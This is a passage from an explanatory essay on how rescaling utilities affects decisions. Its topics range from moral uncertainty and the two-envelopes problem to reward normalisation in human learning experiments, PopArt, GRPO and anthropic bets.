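Head counts can also lead to an outcome that is worse on every theory. Suppose there are three yes-or-no choices. Each "yes" is 1 unit better than "no" on two of the three theories and 10 units worse on the third, which is a different theory each time. "Yes" wins every head count, but three "yes" choices together are 8 units worse on every theory. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that a range of methods that avoid comparing theories directly, including equal variance, can recommend sequences of choices that are worse on every theory the agent takes seriously.

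A broad method requires the agent to weight each possible option when setting the scale. If it used its current probabilities as weights, the scale would change as the agent learned more. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore use the probabilities the agent had before seeing any evidence. They accept that hardly anyone could work out this scale in practice, and say they are describing what would be correct, not a procedure for doing it.

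A broad scale protects the agent from a change in the menu, but not from the kind of discovery that Karni and Vierø describe. An agent that had never imagined V can't have included it in its starting probabilities. Suppose it now gives V a share of 1% and reduces the shares of X, Y and W from a third each to 33%. On equal-variance scales, X now beats Y by 2.76 to 2.63, even if V isn't on offer. The compromise between the theories has changed, although the update kept all the old ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and each theory ranks everything as before.

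Resetting a scale can also hide real changes. In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) imagine two people whose well-being is 40 and 70 under one policy, and 50 and 50 under another. Society chooses the first policy because its sum is larger, but gives priority to the worse off whenever anyone falls below a certain level. Then everybody's well-being halves, to 20 and 35 under the first policy and 25 and 25 under the second, and society switches to the second. Halving the unit of measurement would return the numbers to 40 and 70, and 50 and 50, although nobody would be better off. A procedure that uses only the numbers would then have to switch back to the first policy. Morreau and Weymark solve this by recording the scale along with the numbers, much as an agent halfway through an update can label each utility with its scale.

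### Each worth more than the other

Suppose B is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as A or a tenth as much. On average, B is worth 5.05 times as much as A (half of 10 plus half of 0.1). By the same reasoning, A is worth 5.05 times as much as B on average.

| | If B is worth ten times A | If B is worth a tenth of A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A, with A as the unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
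| Value of B, with A as the unit | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| Value of A, with B as the unit | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Value of B, with B as the unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. In the original puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one of them reasons that the other is equally likely to contain double or half as much. That would make it worth 1.25 times as much on average, so they should swap. After swapping, they could reason the same way and swap back. The mistake is to use "the amount in my hand" as a unit, because that amount is larger when swapping loses money. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, swapping either gains or loses £10.

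Measuring in pounds solves the original puzzle because a pound is worth the same in both cases. In the table, changing the unit from A to B divides the numbers in one case by 10 and multiplies them in the other by 10, so the relative weight of the two cases changes by a factor of 100. If the cases are moral theories, there may be no common unit like the pound for deciding which weighting is right.

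Brian Tomasik discusses this in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In his example, we can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. On one view, every animal counts equally. On another, animals count in proportion to their number of neurons, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human (a figure Tomasik notes is out of date). Sparing the elephants is twice as good as sparing the human on the first view and half as good on the second. With even odds on the two views, the pair of elephants has an expected value of 1.25 humans, but the human has an expected value of 1.25 pairs of elephants.

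He separates this from a case where only the facts are uncertain. Suppose we value one measurable kind of brain activity, and we know that a human has 1 unit of it and two elephants together have either 0.5 or 2. The elephants' average is 1.25, and there is no puzzle, because the human has 1 unit in both cases. With two moral views, we are free to multiply all the values on one of them by 1,000. If we do that to the view that favours the human, the human's average becomes 500.5 and the elephants' becomes 251.

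The problem can also arise when a person isn't sure of their own preferences. Tomasik retells an example by Alex Mennen in which somebody prefers C to B and B to A, but doesn't know whether the gap between A and C is twice or ten times the gap between A and B. The two possibilities are equally likely. The person must choose between B and a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1 in both cases, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 1.2 compared with 1. If A is set to 0 and C to 1 instead, B has the higher expected utility, 0.3 compared with 0.2.

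Putting both theories on 0–1 scales would give a definite answer, which for the human and the elephants is a tie at 0.5 each. Tomasik doesn't accept this method in general, partly because it would favour selfishness. Somebody who is unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals can raise their own welfare by a large fraction of its range far more easily than they can raise all animals' welfare by a similar fraction. He prefers a moral parliament, in which imagined delegates for each view bargain over how to divide the agent's resources.

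Another answer is that much of the apparent moral uncertainty is really factual. Perhaps we care about how bad pain feels, and don't know how bad it feels to an elephant. Human pain is then the natural unit, because it's the pain we know and the reason we care about pain at all. On the numbers above, this favours the elephants. But an alien could just as reasonably use its own pain as the unit. If humans and aliens each thought the other's pain was equally likely to matter ten times as much or a tenth as much, each would conclude that the other's mattered more. One could reply that a human's stubbed toe, as the human feels it, should count the same as an alien's, as the alien feels it. This makes the units match, but it's a further assumption about value that neither could establish by measurement.

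Fixing the unit by experience seems right when the theories agree that felt pain is what matters. It does not help compare how bad a stubbed toe is according to a utilitarian with how bad a small lie is according to someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself.

### Parties with different beliefs

So far, the people or theories we combined have disagreed only about values. When they also disagree about the facts, evidence should change how much weight each one gets. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when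 it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry it out. If Alice has between a third and two thirds of the weight, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If she has more than two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if she has less than a third, Bob always gets it.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that such a policy must, at every step, maximise a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Each party's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to everything the machine has observed.

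Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and they give red probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. If both had given red a probability of 0.5, both weights would have halved to 0.25, and splitting would have scored higher, 10 to 7.5. When everyone gives the observed outcome the same probability, all the weights are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

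The proof treats the weights as probabilities, as if a hidden coin decided whether the world works as Alice believes and her utilities count, or as Bob believes and his count. Maximising the weighted sum is then a single agent's decision under uncertainty, and the weights shift because the agent conditions on evidence about the coin. The robot with fixed weights goes wrong because it updates Alice's and Bob's beliefs separately, so that each set of probabilities sums to 1. That divides Alice's part of the total by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Either division would not change the choice of one agent deciding alone, but together they are a partial rescaling.

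The shifts can be large. If Alice assigns a probability of 80% to each of ten observations and Bob assigns 20%, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 4^10, or about a million.

A Pareto-optimal machine can be unfair. Critch points out that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may do better to trade some of her weight for his information than to bet against him. The parties may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. They also have to keep to the agreement after the evidence comes in, but once the cake turns out to be green, Alice would rather have a robot that splits it.

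## People and programs that adjust their scale while learning

A scale can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Someone who has spent an hour choosing between ten-cent prizes may come to treat ten cents as a lot of money, and then overrate it when a larger prize from another setting is available.

### Prizes of a euro and prizes of ten cents

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested 60 people, 20 in a first experiment and 40 in a second. Participants saw abstract symbols in fixed pairs and had to learn by trial and error which symbol in each pair was better. In one pair, both symbols could win €1, one of them 75% of the time and the other 25%. A second pair worked the same way with 10 cents. In the other two pairs, the symbols could lose money, €1 in one pair and 10 cents in the other,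 with the same 25% and 75% chances. Participants then chose between the symbols in every possible pairing of the eight, without feedback.

The symbol that won 10 cents 75% of the time was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the one that won €1 25% of the time was worth 25 cents. Yet across all the combinations in the final test, participants chose the 10-cent symbol 71% of the times it appeared and the €1 symbol only 41%. They also chose the 10-cent symbol more often when the two appeared together. They even chose a symbol that sometimes lost 10 cents, and never won anything, more often than one that sometimes won 10 cents and never lost.

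LNC2's *Economic choices* (2021), a summary from Stefano Palminteri's laboratory in Paris, describes a larger study that Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri ran with nearly a thousand people. One pair of symbols gave averages of 7.5 and 2.5 points, and another gave 0.75 and 0.25. When participants later chose between the symbol that averaged 2.5 points and the one that averaged 0.75, they strongly preferred the 0.75 symbol.

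Bavard and colleagues explain their results with two adjustments. Range adaptation divides each outcome by the size of the outcomes in its pair, so winning €1 in one pair and winning 10 cents in another both count as 1. Reference-point centering moves the zero, so that in a losing pair a loss counts as 0 and avoiding one counts as 1. Someone who adjusted completely would value the 10-cent symbol at 0.75 and the €1 symbol at 0.25. The rescaling is partial because it multiplies the 10-cent outcomes by ten relative to the €1 outcomes. This reverses the choice because the €1 symbol was only about 3.3 times as good before rescaling.

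The participants didn't adjust completely. The best-fitting model gives weight ω to the adjusted outcome and 1 − ω to the amount in euros, and the average ω was about 0.5. At ω = 0.5, winning 10 cents counts as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and winning €1 counts as 1. The 10-cent symbol is then worth 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41 and the €1 symbol 0.25. On these averages, any ω above about 0.26 puts the two symbols in the wrong order.

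Two other explanations fitted less well. People might have a utility for money that levels off, so that €1 counts for little more than 10 cents. That could account for the choice between the two winning symbols, but no such utility makes losing 10 cents better than winning 10 cents. Or people might learn the true amounts and adjust them only when they choose, but then they would still have had the true amounts to compare in the final test.

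### How a moving scale helps

The adjustment makes learning within a pair easier. Someone who follows the logit rule with a precision of 6 makes more mistakes when the values are closer together. In the €1 pair, the two symbols differ by 0.5, and this person picks the better one 95% of the time. In the 10-cent pair, they differ by 0.05, and the rate falls to 57%. Dividing each pair by its own range makes the difference 0.5 in both, so the success rate is 95% in both. A neuron's firing rate also has a limited range, which gives a brain some reason to use that range for the differences it currently faces.

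The data fit this account. Participants with a higher ω did better at picking the right symbol in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the final test, where ω explained 42% of the differences between people. Adaptation also grew with practice. A model with no adjustment predicted choices better in the first 40 trials of a session, while a model with complete adjustment predicted them better in the last 40. People adapted more in the second experiment, where they also saw what the other symbol would have paid on half the trials. Those who had worked out the structure of the task also adapted more. In the 2021 study, the wrong preference was stronger when the learning phase had been easier.

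These errors seem to come from people learning only what they needed for the learning phase, rather than from carelessness, since nothing in that phase rewards knowing how a €1 symbol compares with a 10-cent one. In two further experiments, people who expected that they would later have to compare symbols from different pairs learned values closer to the absolute amounts than people who didn't expect this.

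### Rescaling or repetition

Two of the ways to adjust rewards to their context are divisive normalisation, which divides each reward by the sum of the rewards on offer, and range normalisation, which puts them on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the options are worth 86 and 14 points, the better one gets 0.86 by the first method and 1 by the second. Adding an option worth 50 lowers the 0.86 to 0.57 but leaves the 1 unchanged. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports eight experiments with 500 people that varied the ranges and the number of options. Range normalisation fitted participants' choices better than divisive normalisation did.

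People may not be adjusting their scale at all, though. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people get an extra, internal reward for meeting their goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available. If the best outcome in a pair earns an extra 1 and anything else earns 0, averaging this with the money in euros gives the same values as before, 0.55 for winning 10 cents and 1 for winning €1. The two theories make different predictions when there are three options. With 86, 50 and 14 points, the middle option gets 0.5 under range normalisation but no internal reward, because it isn't the best.

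Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) propose habit as a simpler explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. During training, people repeatedly choose the better 10-cent symbol because it is the better of its pair, and they keep choosing it in the test. In their model, the learner keeps all rewards at their true size, but each choice strengthens the tendency to repeat it. They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed data from 350 others, including the 60 from 2018.

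Their best evidence comes from varying how much people practised. In one task, people practised two pairs of symbols equally often. Each pair had a good symbol that paid out about 70% of the time, but the other symbol was much worse in one pair and only a little worse in the other. In the test, 73% of people preferred the good symbol from the pair with the bigger gap, where they had picked it more consistently. In another task, the pair with the smaller gap came up 50 times in training and the pair with the bigger gap 30 times, and only 29% preferred the good symbol from the pair with the bigger gap. If people were simply dividing by the range, it is hard to see why extra rounds would reverse the preference.

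The repetition model also outperformed every other model that Wagner and colleagues tried. However, some of the preference may have come from confidence, because extra rounds give participants more evidence as well as a stronger habit, and participants were more certain about the symbols they had chosen more often.

If habit is the right explanation, people have one steady scale and add a bonus to only some options. Adding this bonus isn't a positive affine transformation either, so it can reverse choices, as a partial rescaling can.

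### Language models with the same bias

In 2024, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri gave a task of this kind to two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B (*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*). Both models showed a bias towards options that had done well relative to their alternatives. Each prompt included a complete record of the earlier outcomes, so forgetting the amounts can't explain the bias.

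A second paper by the same researchers, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), looks at how the bias arises. The models' choices fit a simple learning rule well, one that turns each outcome into a relative value as it comes in. Hayes and colleagues also found preliminary signs of relative values in the last hidden layer of a model trained only to predict text, so the later training that turns such a model into an assistant is probably not the only cause. These models are several generations old, and the results don't show how strong the bias is in current ones. Habit is a possible explanation here too, because a program that predicts text may continue the pattern of choices in its prompt.

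### Reward scale in reinforcement learning

The models of human learning in these studies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The program looks for a good policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Multiplying every reward by 10 is a global rescaling, so the best policy stays the best. (Adding a constant to every reward is less safe. If one policy earns 20 points in 10 steps and another earns 15 in 30 steps, an extra point per step makes the totals 30 and 45.)

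Rescaling rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change whether a program finds it. Some programs add a bonus for trying something new. With a bonus of 1, an untried route worth 4.5 scores 5.5 and beats a familiar one worth 5. If we multiply the rewards by 10 but leave the bonus at 1, the familiar route wins by 50 to 46.

The scale of the rewards also affects how much a neural network changes after each error. The network predicts future reward by passing its input through several layers, and it learns by adjusting all of them. In a simple case, the prediction is w × h, where w belongs to the last layer and h to an earlier one. The standard method changes h by the step size times w times the error. If w is 2, h is 1 and the target is 3, the error is 1, and a step size of 0.01 moves h to 1.02. Because w also increases slightly, the prediction rises from 2 to about 2.05. If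 the rewards are 10 times larger, with w at 20 and the target at 30, the error is 10. The same step size then moves h from 1 to 3, and the prediction jumps from 20 to about 60, twice the target.

Both w and the error grew by a factor of 10, so the change in h grew by a factor of 100. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that there is no good reason for the earlier layers to depend on the scale in this way. Their work was motivated by a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Rewards in Pong are 1 or −1, but eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. To handle this range, the program's designers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so a ghost earned no more than any other reward of at least 1. The program then learned to collect rewards often rather than to get a high score, and sometimes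 played quite differently as a result.

The training method also matters. Many programs use Adam, which divides each adjustment by the typical size of recent ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam seems to cancel much of the difference in scale when a network makes a single kind of prediction. With plain gradient descent, the same kind of program performed at around chance level whatever the step size.

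### Moving the scale and keeping the predictions

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called PopArt, which resets the scale during learning without disturbing what the program has already learned. The network works with normalised numbers, and the program converts them back to points:

prediction = σ(wh + b) + μ.

Here h is the output of the earlier layers, w and b are the last layer's parameters, μ is a running average of the targets, and σ is a running estimate of their standard deviation. When a new target Y arrives, the program moves μ a fraction β of the way towards Y. It updates ν, a running average of the squared targets, in the same way, then sets σ² to ν − μ².

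Changing σ and μ would normally change every prediction. To prevent this, the program chooses a new w′ and b′ for the last layer, such that for every h,

σ′(w′h + b′) + μ′ = σ(wh + b) + μ.

The terms with h have to match, and so do the terms without it. That gives the two updates:

w′ = (σ / σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′.

If μ is 50, σ is 10, β is 0.2 and a target of 70 arrives, the average becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54. The average square was 50² + 10² = 2,600 and becomes 0.8 × 2,600 + 0.2 × 4,900 = 3,060, so σ′² is 3,060 − 54² = 144 and σ′ is 12. If w was 0.6 and b was 1, the updates give w′ = 0.5 and b′ = 0.5.

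| h | Prediction before | With new μ and σ, old last layer | With new μ and σ, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| 10 | 120 | 138 | 120 |

The middle column is a positive affine transformation of the first (multiply by 1.2 and subtract 6), so the predictions are still in the right order. The problem arises in the next round of learning, because such programs often build their targets by adding the reward just received, which is in the original points, to a prediction of what will follow, which is on the stretched scale. This is the same mistake as counting a treatment's benefits on a new scale and its costs on the old one.

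PopArt also limits the damage from a sudden huge reward. If the program updates μ and σ before it learns from the target, the normalised target can't be further from 0 than √((1 − β)/β). With β at 0.0001, this limit is just under 100, even if the reward is a million times larger than any before it. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a later version that learned first and updated the scale afterwards. Its designers could have rescaled first but didn't find it necessary.

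### A different factor for each question

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a popular way of training language models to reason. It uses a separate scaling factor for each question and doesn't compensate for it, whereas PopArt changes the scale of all the predictions together and then compensates. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer earns a reward, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

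Here are two questions with eight answers each.

| Right and wrong answers | Standard deviation | Advantages before dividing | Advantages after dividing | Total size before | Total size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −1 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.33 | 0.125 and −0.875 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 1.75 | 5.29 |

The division multiplies the first question's advantages by 2 and the second's by about 3. If the model could learn each question separately, the division would affect only the speed of learning, since the right answer would still earn more than the wrong one. But one network answers all the questions, and an adjustment that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose an adjustment would raise the chance of a right answer by 1 percentage point on the first question and lower it by 0.8 points on the second. It would improve the average, so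 training on undivided rewards would make that adjustment. After the division, the gain counts as 2 and the loss as 2.4, so training makes the opposite adjustment.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised the method on these grounds in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. GRPO divides by a spread computed separately for each question, so questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, which have a small spread, get extra weight. Programs often compute the spread over a whole batch of questions instead, which gives every question the same factor. Liu and colleagues found a second partial rescaling, in which GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 words therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per word of a wrong answer of 100 words, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones.

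Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), drops both divisions. They compared the two methods on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition mathematics problems. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO kept answers shorter, especially wrong ones, and the model's reasoning was about as good. This is good evidence against dividing by length. We can conclude much less about dividing by the spread, because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once.

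Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards determines the size of its training update. GRPO divides by this number, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero because all the answers are right or all are wrong. They tested this on Big-Math, a large set of problems with difficulty ratings, and in a controlled training run, and conclude that dividing by the standard deviation affects where learning happens and how strongly.

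*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, exaggerates when it describes GRPO as giving the most weight to questions that are almost decided and almost none to contested ones. The single wrong answer in the 7–1 group does get the largest advantage in the table, but the evenly split question has the larger total in absolute value, 8 against 5.29. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the ratio between the two totals from 2.3 to 1.5.

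It may also be reasonable to give some questions a larger factor than others. If a model solves a hard problem once in 64 attempts, someone might well want it to learn as much as possible from that success, and the division gives that problem about four times the factor of one it solves half the time. But the division gives the same factor to a problem that the model gets right 63 times out of 64, where the one failure may be a slip or a grading error.

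## When one world turns out far larger than another

Like training questions, some possible worlds deserve a larger factor than others. An agent may not know which of several worlds it lives in, and it may find out that one of them would contain far more of what it cares about than it had thought. How much a world affects a choice between two options depends on its probability multiplied by the difference between the options' utilities there. We can call this product the world's pull. (As in the weather example, we assume that the choice doesn't affect which world is real.)

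Suppose worlds S and L are equally likely. Option A is better than option B by 3 units in S, and B is better than A by 2 units in L.

| What grows a thousandfold | Pull of S towards A | Pull of L towards B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| The stakes in both worlds | 1,500 | 1,000 | A |
| The stakes in L only | 1.5 | 1,000 | B |

A smaincrease in L would also have changed the choice, because B is better whenever the factor for L is more than 1.5 times the factor for S. These are changes of stakes, and the table is based on the assumption that a thousand times as much value has a thousand times the utility, which isn't true of an agent whose utilities have a ceiling.

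### When the news comes in two parts

Suppose an agent hears on Monday that the stakes in L are a thousand times larger than it thought, and on Tuesday that the same is true of S. It switches from A to B on Monday and back to A on Tuesday. If it had no reason on Monday to expect the second report, B was the right choice that day, even though the agent would have chosen A if it had also known about S.

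Another agent might receive both reports on Monday but apply only the one about L. It also chooses B, even though its own evidence implies that A is better by 500 units. This agent hasn't finished updating, like the agent that had tripled the utility of A but not of B. We can tell the two agents apart by checking whether finishing the calculation, with no further evidence, would change the choice.

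An agent may also suspect on Monday that the news about L applies to S. If it gives this probability p, it should multiply the stakes in S by the expected factor, 1 + 999p. The pull of S is then 1.5 × (1 + 999p), which is more than 1,000 if p is above about two thirds. In that case, the agent should stay with A without waiting for Tuesday. If p is a half, B is better on Monday, but the agent should avoid making a permanent choice if it can, because waiting a day gives it a 50% chance of finding out that A is better by 500 units. The delay is therefore worth up to 250 units.

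### What size multiplies

A larger world doesn't always have larger stakes. Suppose L turns out to contain a trillion extra happy people in a distant galaxy whom the agent can't affect. A total utilitarian adds the same amount for them to both A and B, so the pull of L is still 1.

For an average utilitarian, the extra people weaken the pull of L, because any gain is spread over a larger population. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives an example with two coupons. One pays £1 if an event occurs that ensures humanity's survival, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated and equally likely event occurs. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, and there will be 1,000 billion humans in total if humanity survives and 100 billion if it doesn't. A pound then adds ten times as much to the average in the smaller population as in the larger one. The survival coupon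 pays out only in the larger population, while the other is equally likely to pay out in either, so the unrelated coupon is worth (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 times as much to an average utilitarian. The agent gives both events the same probability, although someone watching it choose the unrelated coupon might conclude that it expects humanity to die out.

People no longer add just a constant to the agent's utility if its choice affects whether they will exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that each century's delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10^38 human lives, most of them simulated on planet-sized computers. For a total utilitarian, the value at stake in colonisation is proportional to the number of stars. Preventing a disaster matters even more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom concludes that lowering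 the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

The stakes don't grow with the number of stars on every moral view. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism that counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of today's people live long enough to use the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people (the population when he was writing), or 240 billion years in total, however many stars there are. Finding twice as many stars would therefore double the stakes for a total utilitarian but leave them unchanged on this view. If today's people had even a small chance of living for billions of years, though, the stakes could be astronomical on both views.

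### Copies that make the same choice

A large world might also contain copies of the agent. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate, identical rooms if tails. It then offers to sell each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody can tell whether they have a copy, but two copies would reason alike, so either both buy or neither does.

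This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, and philosophers disagree about how probable tails is for someone who wakes up in one of the rooms. One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who might exist, which makes the probability of tails 2/3. The most they should pay for the coupon depends on this probability and on how many of the gains in tails they count.

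| Probability of tails | Gains counted in tails | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | One person's | 50p |
| 1/2 | Both people's | 67p |
| 2/3 | One person's | 67p |
| 2/3 | Both people's | 80p |

The two middle rows agree because the factor of 2 for the second person can go into either the probability or the utility. Including it in both is a mistake. Someone willing to pay 80p would buy at 75p. The two copies would then gain 50p between them after tails, and the one person would lose 75p after heads, for an average loss of 12.5p per toss.

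Armstrong avoids the argument about probabilities by giving tails its ordinary probability of 1/2 and asking which decision is best, given that the copies decide together. The best decision depends on what the copies care about. A total utilitarian adds up the gains and pays up to 67p. An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people the machine created and pays up to 50p, because two people who gain 25p each have an average gain of 25p.

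One kind of selfish agent cares about only one of the two people the machine might create. In heads, the machine is equally likely to have created the other person, so the agent ignores half of the possible losses. In tails, it ignores one of the two gains. Buying at a price of £x has an expected utility of 1 − 1.5x for the total utilitarian and 0.5 − 0.75x for this agent. The second formula is half of the first, which is a global rescaling, so both agents pay up to 67p.

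Armstrong points out that this factor of two does matter to agents with a mixture of these preferences. The average utilitarian's expected utility is 0.5 − x. An agent that adds this to the total utilitarian's expected utility will pay up to 60p, while one that adds it to the selfish agent's will pay up to 57p.

The number of copies can be much larger than two. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favors neither possibility. A "presumptuous philosopher" uses the self-indication assumption to conclude that the larger universe is almost certainly real, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong supposes that there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. If they are total utilitarians, the bet is reasonable, because in the larger universe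 a trillion trillion of them make it and all their winnings count. If each cares only about their own winnings, they should bet at even odds, because a correct guess earns a single prize in either universe. If each universe contains one philosopher, the number of other observers makes no difference to how they should bet.

Armstrong's approach seems right for bets like these. It explains why two people who agree about everything physical could accept such different odds. But it doesn't determine how confident the philosopher should be about the size of the universe, which still matters to someone who just wants to know what the universe is like.

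### Short-lived simulations of Earth

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik applies this reasoning to whether altruists should try to relieve suffering now or influence the far future. The case for the far future is that it might contain 10^30 times as much experience as the next century or two on Earth, which could outweigh everything else. But advanced civilisations might run many short simulations of planets like ours. Some copies of us would then live in simulations, where helping others in the short term still does good but there is no far future to influence.

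Suppose there are three simulated Earths for every real one, and the real one's future will contain 6.5 times as much experience as its present. An altruist who reasons as one randomly chosen copy has a 1/4 chance of being on the real Earth, so influencing the future is worth 1/4 × 6.5, or about 1.6 times as much as helping now. An altruist who reasons as all four copies at once can influence one future worth 6.5 or help four Earths worth 1 each, which gives the same ratio. As with the coupons, it would be a mistake to use the 1/4 chance and also count the help four times, which would reduce the ratio to about 0.4 and make short-term help look better.

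Tomasik's general formula for the value of far-future work divided by the value of short-term help is

T × D / (E/N + F).

E is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the amount in an average civilisation's far future. F is the fraction of far-future experience that takes place in simulations of planets whose inhabitants are about to colonise space. T is how much more a unit of future experience matters, for example because it is more intense, and D discounts the far future because it is harder to influence.

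Suppose E/N is 10^−30. Tomasik roughly estimates T at 10^4, D at 10^−3 and F at 10^−6. Without simulations, F would be 0 and the ratio would be 10^31. With them, it is about 10^7. If the future turned out to be a million times larger, the ratio without simulations would rise to 10^37, but the ratio with them would hardly change. A larger future has more room for simulations, so the number of copies who can help in the short term grows along with the value of the future, just as S and L both grew a thousandfold in the earlier case.

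The argument works even if we doubt that such simulations exist. If they have only a 1% chance of existing, short-term help still has 1% of its multiplied value, and the ratio is about 10^9. The estimate of F matters more. Tomasik says F could be close to 100% or below 10^−15, which would put the ratio anywhere from 10 to 10^16. If most simulations ran for as long as the real future, F would be close to zero, and far-future work would regain most of its advantage. So the argument gives a good reason to doubt that far-future work is 10^31 times as valuable as short-term help, but it leaves the true ratio very uncertain.

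One can also doubt that helping a thousand identical people in identical simulations is a thousand times as good as helping one. If it isn't, short-term help no longer gains value in proportion to the number of simulations it is repeated in. Far-future work would lose value too, though less if future minds were more varied. Tomasik replies with Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere whatever we do. If extra copies of an experience didn't matter, nobody could do any harm by causing pain.

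### Tom and Eve

Two people who expect the size of the universe to affect their stakes differently can gain by making a deal before they know its size. Wei Dai gave an example in 2014. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about her own near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to be able to support 10^120 or 3^^^3 computing operations.

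The arrows in 3^^^3 stand for repeated operations. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, in which each 3 is raised to the power of everything above it. That equals 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of just four 3s has more than three trillion digits, while 10^120 has 121.

Under the deal, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and Eve gives Tom $100,000 if it is large. Eve would enjoy a dollar about equally in either universe, so she expects to gain half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100,000, or $450,000. Tom wants money to make a good future more likely, and he values a good future vastly more in the large universe.

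Suppose a dollar is worth v to Tom if the universe is small and R times as much if it is large. His expected gain is

0.5 × (100,000 × R − 1,000,000) × v,

which is positive if R is more than 10. Multiplying all of Tom's utilities by a billion would multiply v by a billion and leave R the same, so it wouldn't affect whether he should accept. The same is true if both universes turn out to have a thousand times as much room for value as he thought. But if only the small universe does, R is divided by a thousand, and if that makes it less than 10, Tom should refuse. The deal depends on the ratio between the universes, and a ratio of 11 would be enough. Making the large universe as big as 3^^^3 only widens the range of terms that Tom would accept. At even odds, he gains if he pays less than R dollars in the small universe for each dollar he gets in the large one, and Eve gains if he pays more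 than 1.

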